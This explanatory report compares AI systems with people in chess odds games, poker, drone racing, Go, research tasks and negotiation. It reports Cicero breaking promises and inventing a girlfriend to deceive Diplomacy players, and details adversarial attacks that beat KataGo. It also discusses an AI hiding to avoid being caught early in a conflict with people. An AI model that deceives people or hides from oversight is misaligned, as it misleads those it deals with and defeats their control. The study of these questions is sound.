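In Dota 2, the choice of heroes, the characters that each team controls, seems to have mattered more than reflexes. OpenAI (2018) reported that the audience had deliberately given the program a bad line-up for the game it lost. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) lists three differences between that event and the two defeats later in the month: better opponents, heroes chosen by a third party, and the removal of the last major restriction on the rules. Because all three changed at once, nobody can say which one caused the defeats. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, thought that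 the program's reactions in the match against OG looked more like those of a very skilled person, but noted that the game was still restricted in much the same ways.

Results can also differ widely when a program's reaction delay matches that of human players. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes three versions of a program, each with a delay averaging 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides used the same character with the same skills. The aggressive version won 11 of its 12 games against professionals, the balanced version 5 of 12 and the defensive version 5 of 10.

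When nobody can work out the exact human equivalent, the tester can set a limit that is clearly too strict. If the AI still wins with half the speed of its opponents, it didn't win because of speed. If it loses, the result is harder to interpret, because the limit may have caused the loss.

### Chess with pieces missing

Limits remove one of the AI's advantages, while a handicap gives the human an advantage that would normally decide the game. The tester increases the handicap until each side scores 50%, and its size then measures the AI's lead. This method works even when no person could beat the AI in an ordinary game.

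The usual handicap in chess is to remove some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. By the traditional count, a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an early match at knight odds. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, describes Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess.

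| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Strong players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
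| Queen, in exchange for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 20–14 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute) | Drawn |

The games in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) are the most informative, because the human players had plenty of time, were supervised and could win prize money. Their ratings averaged 2166, well above a typical club player's. Leela scored 71% against them, which is a lead of 155 points by the Elo formula, so it performed like a player rated 2321 despite starting without a rook. It moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one computer. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, according to another chess program. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Most of the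 field was aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

The value of a handicap depends heavily on the time limit. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela's performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Even one extra second per move matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% against the strongest entrants. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and after several more days the prize went to Xiong, who had lost more games than he won on the first day. Xiong credited his earlier practice against the queen-odds version. Describing the handicap as "a queen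 for a knight" is therefore incomplete without the time limit and the opponent's experience.

### Can material make up for intelligence?

Some writers on AI risk have used odds games as evidence about a conflict between people and a more intelligent AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared such a conflict to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the amateur can't expect to win. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. Titotal, who had an estimated rating of about 1100, won nine games out of ten with an extra queen and about half with two extra bishops, but needed about 50 games to win once with an extra rook.

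The method was to exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once the knights and bishops are gone, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and fewer pieces are left to set traps with. By analogy, titotal argued that people could defeat a cleverer AI if they caught it early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

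Stockfish turned out to be a poor choice for measuring this because it looks for the best move against perfect replies, and a side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays. The Leela odds programs assume that a human opponent will make mistakes, so they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares facing them to playing chess while tired. According to Leela's developers, a person now needs to be close to an international master, a title that usually means a rating of about 2400, to break even in blitz with an extra queen. More thinking time would lower that rating, but even a drop of 600 points, as seen at rook odds, would leave it far above 1100.

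So titotal was right that a large enough material advantage beats skill, but badly underestimated how large it has to be. The error came from weak elicitation, since nobody doubted Stockfish's skill at ordinary chess. When an AI loses with a handicap, that shows only that this version, set up this way, couldn't overcome it.

Chess results don't show how large an army would be equivalent to a queen. As titotal acknowledged, the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side. One reader objected that catching an AI early is also a contest of intelligence, which the AI might win by hiding. Humans may not have more resources either. In Karnofsky's scenario, several hundred million coordinated copies give the AI an advantage in numbers as well as intelligence. The chess results are better evidence about how to measure an AI's lead than about who would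 win a conflict between humans and AI.

### Equal time in AI research

METR's RE-Bench (2024) shows how much a result can depend on the time limit, even when it is the same for both sides. It consisted of seven open-ended AI research tasks, such as making code run faster, and METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts and AI agents worked separately on the same tasks, and the agents could divide their hours among several attempts and keep the best one.

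When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents could write and test an idea more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped most at the start, but people gained more from each additional hour. Reporting only the two-hour result or only the 32-hour result would be misleading, even though both are accurate.

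The human lead at longer budgets has since largely disappeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. It puts the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

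METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is and doesn't involve equal hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure depends on which people set the times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure would then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The rate of improvement is more robust, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

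Preparation accounts for some of the differences between people. On a set of real software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One change took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. An AI that works as fast as a contractor who is new to the code may still be much slower than the person who would normally do the job.

### Matched and unmatched tests

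The argument for matching resources is that it isolates skill. If a thousand copies of an AI beat one expert, the result could come from good decisions or from numbers, and how ten copies would do against five experts would be hard to predict from it. Matching can also help a defender choose a countermeasure. For instance, researchers have tested an AI persuader at limited speed. If an AI's advantage disappears under such a limit, a website could reduce the threat by slowing down suspicious accounts, but if the advantage remains, slowing them down is unlikely to help.

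The argument against matching resources is that attackers don't have to accept limits. Someone who can afford 32 agents will use 32, and a network exercise that set 32 agents against teams of eight students was closer to that situation than eight against eight would have been. For the same reason, results for AI penetration testers, which look for ways into a client's network, should include their hourly cost. A low price lets even a mediocre attacker try targets that no skilled criminal would have had time for. A test that excluded the AI's speed and cheap copies would miss much of the danger it is meant to measure.

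Equal resources can hide the danger, but a test with unequal resources can also exaggerate it. Real defenders have colleagues, years of knowledge of their own network and their own AI systems. If many agents beat one volunteer at an unfamiliar computer, that is weak evidence that they could break into a bank. The test is realistic only if both sides have roughly the resources they would have in a real attack, and a criminal gang's budget is very different from an intelligence agency's.

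Neither kind of test can replace the other, so a report should give the results of both. It should name the resource that was equal in the matched test, and state what each side had and what it cost in the unmatched one. Scores at several budgets are better than a score at one, as the RE-Bench results show. It would also help to report the ratio at which the sides break even, as chess players do. In the example of the 20 flaws, two runs of the agent find nine on average and three find between ten and eleven, so one expert is worth between two and three runs. If the price of running the agent halves, the expert's fee buys 40 runs instead of 20, but the break-even ratio stays the same.

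## Public matches in games and sport

In a staged match, both sides agree to the rules beforehand, the human is usually among the best in the world and badly wants to win, and everyone can see who won. Few other tests of AI have all these features. The drawbacks are that a match usually consists of only a few games, the organisers choose the conditions, and the rules exclude nearly everything people do outside the game.

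Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov shows how little one match can establish. The program won 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. IBM's engineers could adjust it between games, Kasparov had none of its recent games to study, and IBM then retired it without a rematch. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was clearer, but it took only five games. The belief that programs are better than people at chess and Go rests mainly on the many games that later programs won.

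### Removing luck from poker

Luck is a bigger problem in poker, where a beginner with good cards can beat a professional. Players measure their results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Five big blinds per hundred hands is a good profit, but a player can win or lose a hundred big blinds in a single hand, so the result of a short match depends mostly on who got the better cards.

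Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals in January 2017. The organisers divided the professionals into two pairs and used every deal twice, so that both sides got the same lucky cards. If Libratus held two aces against one professional, another professional in a separate room held the same aces against Libratus. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, far more than chance could explain. Each night it worked out better replies to the bet sizes the professionals had used to probe it, so any weakness they found might be gone the next day.

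Swapping cards is much harder to arrange with six players at a table. Brown and Sandholm instead used a statistical correction called AIVAT for Pluribus, a six-player poker program from 2019. AIVAT estimates what each situation is worth on average and subtracts the part of the result that came from chance. If Pluribus gets two aces and wins 20 big blinds, when such a hand wins 15 on average, AIVAT credits it with only 5. The corrections average out to zero over many hands, so they don't favour any player.

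Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Its win rate, corrected for luck, was 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Even with that many hands and the correction, the 95% interval, about −0.1 to 9.7, just includes zero. The result is good but not overwhelming evidence that Pluribus was the better player.

### Drone racing and air combat

DeGeurin (2026) points out in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that AI has mostly beaten people in the simulated and structured environments that suit it. Drone racing takes place in the physical world. Human pilots steer a drone through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h, while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera.

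*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between Swift, a program from the University of Zurich, and three human champions. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the humans had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its total of 15 wins in 25 races is not enough on its own to show that Swift was better than the champions.

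The race times and the causes of Swift's defeats are more informative. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second. Of its ten defeats, four came from colliding with the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower than its opponent. Swift did have some physical advantages. It responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had data from a motion sensor on the drone, while the pilots couldn't feel their drones move. But it took off only about 120 milliseconds before the humans on average, so a quick start explains less than a quarter of the half-second lead. Its camera was also slower than theirs, at 30 frames a second against 120.

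Swift had no information about its opponent and aimed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing. The race was a direct contest because the drones could collide, but Swift flew it as a parallel race.

Its developers had also tuned it on the race track with a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that track exact positions. That help matters, since a later drone, described in *On Your Own* (2025), beat professionals in an arena with such equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

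MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology, won without this help in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues report in *MonoRace* (2026) that the organisers supplied the drone and the track, allowed one camera and a motion sensor, and banned any external positioning system. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, racing each of them once. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents recorded no time. Neither drone has a recorded time in the final. The three champions' fastest recorded time in the tournament was 19.71 seconds.

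Three races are too few for a reliable win rate, especially since one of the two versions that flew them completed only five of its seven flights. But a three-second lead in a race of under twenty seconds is hard to attribute to luck. MonoRace couldn't detect other drones, but this did no harm against single human opponents. In a separate race among four AI drones, it was much faster than the slowest ones, caught up with another team's drone and flew into it.

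There is less public evidence from air combat, where a program must react to an opponent. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program had exact data on both aircraft, guns were the only weapons, and it took head-on shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practise. In 2023, an AI system flew a modified F-16 against a human-piloted one in actual flight, with safety pilots on board. DARPA and the US Air Force announced the flights the following year without saying who had won. The flights showed that the software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, but not how it compares with a good pilot.

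### Robots at the table

A robot playing table tennis must respond to its opponent on every shot. Ace, a robot arm on a track, uses nine cameras to follow the ball and three more systems to measure its spin, according to AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026). In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players with more than ten years' experience and lost both its matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026).

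A year later, the system was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of the system's best-of-three matches between February and April 2026, including two sessions against Shiomi.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
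| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results fit the guess about women better than the one about men. Ace won only some of its matches against Ryuzaki and Igarashi and lost to Ono, and none of these three players has ever ranked above 99th. Ace's level among men is still unclear, because there were few matches and Ono and several others played it only in internal assessments.

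Preparation also favoured the robot. Sony AI had trained Ace on shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals, but all eight players were facing it for the first time. Hirano said that players can exploit a human opponent's emotions and expectations, but that there were none to read in Ace. A professional who had a month to practise against Ace might find something else to exploit, possibly its spin, since the professionals produced much more than Ace could.

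Humanoid robots have also begun to play against famous athletes, but so far only as entertainment, and neither event described here measured the robots' skill. *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (Global Times, 2026) reports that one robot played tennis against Zheng Jie, a former champion, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, fell over during a rally and got up again. *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (Global Times, 2026) reports that another robot rallied with Ding Ning, an Olympic table tennis champion, using ten cameras around the table.

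### How KataGo lost

The best evidence of what practice against a program can achieve comes from Go. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By any ordinary measure, KataGo was far stronger than every human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to build a program solely to beat KataGo.

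The researchers started with an untrained network and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves in those games, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left some hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if the game were already won, and the adversary passed too. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, those stones kept the territory from counting, and KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost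 all of the next thousand games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the second adversary exploited a real weakness in its play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. A careful amateur would see the danger, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

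This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, a setting much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The results form a cycle, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rarer near the top of a game. That may be true in average play, but the KataGo results show that someone can still find a cycle at that level.

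Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing on a public Go server without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people then used the method against several other leading programs.

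A handicap can therefore badly mismeasure strength when one side knows a specific weakness. Pelrine would have lost an ordinary game, even though a player who wins after giving the opponent nine stones is usually taken to be vastly stronger.

This was a human victory, but people had not found the weakness themselves. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took a program that could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Defenders against a hostile AI might not have a copy to practise on, though a company that owned the system would.

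### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old adversary was winning almost no games. After additional training, about half as much as it had originally needed, the adversary won 47% of games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough fixes. One came from KataGo's developer, who had added more training positions, including some from new attacks. For the other, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack it and it learned to defend. They then trained new adversaries against each of the resulting versions.

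| Repair | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More again, from newer attacks (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, different adversary | 512 | 81% |

The rows aren't all comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions. In the nine-round experiment, the repaired program usually beat every adversary it had already met but lost to new ones that used slightly different rings. To a person these look like the same trick, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general idea. The adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing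 power used to train the defender.

One of the new attacks, which did not use a ring, led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did less well against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a professional-level Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself never faces an opponent who would try something its own style of play makes pointless. If they are right, the weakness may be common in systems that train this way, but Go is the only game they tested. The repairs did make the attacks harder, and an attacker who couldn't practise against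 the repaired version might have failed.

### Language models in the arena

Each program described so far plays only one game. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weren't built to play any particular game, so their results might be a better measure of general ability. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google launched in August 2025, has such models play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives these reasons for using games: a model can't look up the answers, the winner is clear, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve.

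Eight models entered the first chess event, and OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament. The full ranking came from more than 40 games between each pair, according to Chessdom. The models received the position as text and had no tools or help checking whether a move was legal. A low rank could therefore reflect poor strategy or a failure to keep track of the board.

Eight models form 28 pairs, so playing 40 games per pair takes 1,120 games. Computers can play them at any hour and repeat them when a new model comes out, while a grandmaster would need months and a large fee. For this practical reason, most of these contests have no human players, so their rankings don't show how the models compare with people.

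Google wrote at the launch that specialised chess programs would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". That was several model generations ago, so it is weak evidence of how well models play in late 2026.

Google has since added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and lie about it while the rest try to identify them. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, they noticed when players' public claims didn't match their votes. Werewolf comes closer than chess to testing deception, an ability that worries people, but the players being deceived are other language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

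### From winning to danger

Stockfish could beat every person alive at chess, but it is harmless because it can't do anything else. A win in a game is evidence that an AI is dangerous only to the extent that the winning skill works outside the game.

Bahnam and colleagues say that MonoRace's speed "immediately" suggests military uses. A weapon that flies that fast without an external positioning system would be hard to stop. But the race, though good evidence about fast flight, provided almost no evidence about pursuit, because MonoRace had the gates' locations, depended on their rectangular shape, and couldn't detect other drones.

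A training method can also transfer to other tasks when the program it produced can't. KataGo, Swift, MonoRace and Ace all learned by trial and error, either in the game or in a simulation. Their victories suggest that this approach can produce expert performance wherever developers can simulate a task accurately and score the result automatically. Flying and aiming meet those conditions fairly well, but persuading a stranger doesn't, because nobody can accurately simulate how the stranger would respond.

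It is unclear whether general models that play games better are also better at other things. Google describes games as "a robust signal" of general problem-solving, but gives no evidence for it. In the puzzle duels that Henniger and Poesia ran, models' results tracked their scores on ordinary benchmarks, but the duels were themselves much like an exam. Chess has produced at least one clear exception. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, played at about 1750 Elo, while GPT-4, which was better at most other tasks, was much less reliable at chess.

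Even a strong correlation between chess ratings and hacking scores would be hard to interpret. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so both would probably rise together even if neither skill helped the other. A better test would be whether, among models that do equally well on ordinary benchmarks, the stronger chess players are also the better hackers. If they aren't, chess ratings add nothing to what the benchmarks already show about hacking ability.

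The ban on tools also makes text-only chess a poor guide to what a model could do in practice. A model with access to a computer can download Stockfish and copy its moves. It would then play better than any human without understanding the game, and a developer relying on its text-only rating would badly underestimate it.

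## Negotiation with human counterparts

In a negotiation, unlike in chess, both sides can gain. Two people bargaining over a used van both expect to gain from a deal, or one of them would walk away, and they compete only over how to divide the gain. A negotiator can therefore fail either by giving too much away or by losing a deal that would have helped both sides.

### Measuring a bargain

Suppose the seller could get $8,000 for the van from a dealer, and the buyer could get a similar van elsewhere for $10,000. Negotiation researchers call such a fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any price between $8,000 and $10,000 leaves both sides better off than with their fallbacks, by $2,000 in total. This total is the value created, or the "pie". The value claimed is the part of the pie one side gets, in dollars or as a percentage. At a price of $9,500, the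 seller claims $1,500, or 75%. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

Suppose two sellers each negotiate with 100 such buyers. The first asks for $9,000, and 95 buyers agree, so the seller gains $95,000. The second insists on $9,500, and only 60 agree, so the seller gains $90,000. The second seller gains more than the buyer in every deal but earns $5,000 less overall than the first, and would have needed 64 deals to earn more. The buyers' total gain falls from $95,000 to $30,000.

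Negotiators can also increase the total value they divide. If delivery is worth $500 to the buyer and costs the seller $100, including it adds $400. A seller who argues only about the price may never find this out.

### Cicero

The best-known test of an AI negotiator against people used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, players talk privately in pairs and make non-binding agreements, then all move at once. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league without telling the other players it was an AI.

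Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents; an equal split among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. No player indicated in messages during the games that they thought they were talking to a machine, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped Cicero's occasional nonsensical messages pass as human mistakes.

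Cicero combined a planning program with a language model. The planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, assuming that people partly seek an advantage and partly do what players have usually done in that position. It then chose Cicero's moves and the moves Cicero would seek from the player it was messaging. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote a message to fit those moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. The planner ran again whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

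Self-play alone, which had worked well in Go, was not enough for Diplomacy. An earlier program trained that way did poorly among human players, even in a version of the game without talking, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect of one another. Cicero's score doesn't show how much of its success came from negotiating, since good tactics would also have raised it.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, disputes this. It cites a game in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, and another in which it attacked a player after agreeing not to. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero made up a girlfriend to explain its absence.

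Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Cicero kept revising its plan, so it could describe the plan truthfully, then find a better one and break its word. This may be what happened in the attack. Revising the plan can't excuse a promise that contradicted it from the start. A filter was supposed to stop such messages, but it caught only 65% of them in a test by Bakhtin and colleagues. The claim about a girlfriend was false, and the planner controlled only what messages said about moves in the game.

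Human players lie in Diplomacy too, so a list of Cicero's lies doesn't show whether it was more deceptive than they were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a way to compare Cicero with human players. The method extracts the moves a player promises in messages and checks them against the player's earlier intentions and final orders.

### Language models against business students

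Unlike Cicero, which could negotiate only in Diplomacy, general language models can bargain over almost anything. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students at the end of a university negotiation course. The students received course credit and feedback and could win money in a lottery, so their pay didn't depend directly on the deal. Each side knew its own fallback but not the other's, and they exchanged messages for up to six rounds.

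In the first exercise, students negotiated to sell a property to GPT-5. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the pie over 68 deals (95% interval about 56% to 65%). In half the deals, it had a scaffold that kept private notes on the student's priorities and planned each message. The scaffold's instructions included making an ambitious early offer and conceding on issues that mattered more to the other side. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with or without the scaffold.

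The result is weaker evidence of superior skill than it looks. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and students never played the exercise against each other, so the buyer's role may have been easier. The 68 deals also exclude failed negotiations, about 8% of the full sample. Counting them would lower both sides' earnings equally, but a human buyer might have failed to reach a deal more or less often.

The second exercise was a negotiation over several issues in a job offer. The students and GPT-5 took turns in the two roles across 40 sessions. GPT-5 had its scaffold, and the students had just received coaching on this type of bargain. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the pie, which isn't significantly different from half. The students may have done better than in the first exercise because of the coaching, the extra issues or the balanced roles.

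Zhu and colleagues also measured value creation in a similar job negotiation, with students and models negotiating separately. Twenty-three pairs of students created 87% of the maximum possible value on average, and pairs of GPT-5 copies created 96%. Claude Opus 4.5 created 80% without the scaffold and 90% with it. GPT-5 may therefore be better at finding a deal that suits both sides than at winning the larger share from a trained person.

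### Bargaining for real money

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 participants, mostly students, at the University of Osaka and paid them according to their results. They told participants facing an AI that it was GPT-5.4. The model received the rules, its role and the history of the current round, but no scaffold or extra reasoning effort.

Two players had to divide 100 points, worth 40 yen each. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

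If both players cared only about money, the first could open by offering 16 points. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100, worth 36 after two delays. To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 in the middle stage, since 60 × 0.6 = 36, leaving 40 for themselves, worth 16 after one delay. The second player should therefore accept 16 at the start.

GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 128 of its 130 opening offers to participants whose pay depended only on their own earnings. People offered GPT-5.4 about 38 points on average. In a third condition, participants knew their pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings instead of their own.

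| People's counterpart | People's average opening offer | Offers below 50 that people accepted | Rounds without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 86.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4, whose earnings might go to a participant | 38.3 | 97.6% | 0% |

Neither side had a clear advantage. People tried to keep about 62 points when they went first, and GPT-5.4 tried to keep 60. Including a fixed fee of 500 yen, participants earned an average of 2,265 yen against GPT-5.4 and 2,242 yen against one another.

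GPT-5.4 also made choices that cost it money. In the second condition, it rejected 20 opening offers and each time proposed a deal that would have left it with less than the offer it had refused. People did the same in all 18 of their rejections in that condition, which economists often interpret as punishing unfairness. The model may have been imitating people or calculating badly. More reasoning effort might have changed its play, so the experiment tested one setup, not the best GPT-5.4 could do.

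The rules of the negotiation can also affect who gains. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers obtained higher prices.

### Professional negotiators

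None of these experiments shows how well an AI bargains against professionals. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students performed about as well as professional negotiators, but that research concerned bargaining between people. Unlike students in a classroom exercise, a professional buyer may have years of experience with one market and a job that depends on the result.

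Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, did recruit professional negotiators for one of three experiments. Participants played a supplier, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. Across the experiments, a chatbot with competitive instructions won larger discounts and better payment terms than one with collaborative instructions, and finished sooner. But the suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more and were keener to deal with it again, so a buyer who gets a good result today may lose later deals, just as the aggressive van seller lost buyers. The experiments compared two ways of instructing a chatbot, so they don't show whether either would outperform a human buyer.

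Companies already use AI systems to negotiate. Walmart, for example, has used chatbots to negotiate with suppliers. But a company's savings don't show whether the AI negotiates better than people unless the company also knows what its own negotiators would have obtained from the same suppliers.

### Tournaments between AI negotiators

Contests between AI systems are much larger because nobody has to recruit a human for each negotiation. In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another. The agents held over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. This was partly a contest between people, but they competed at writing instructions rather than bargaining.

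Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), who helped to run the competition, summarise its results in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Theorists of human negotiation also recommend combining concern for the other side with firmness, though people find the combination hard to keep up.

The clearest evidence that stronger models get better terms from weaker ones comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company had AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel versions of a market, one of which led to real exchanges of goods. In two versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.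 Haiku sold one broken bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

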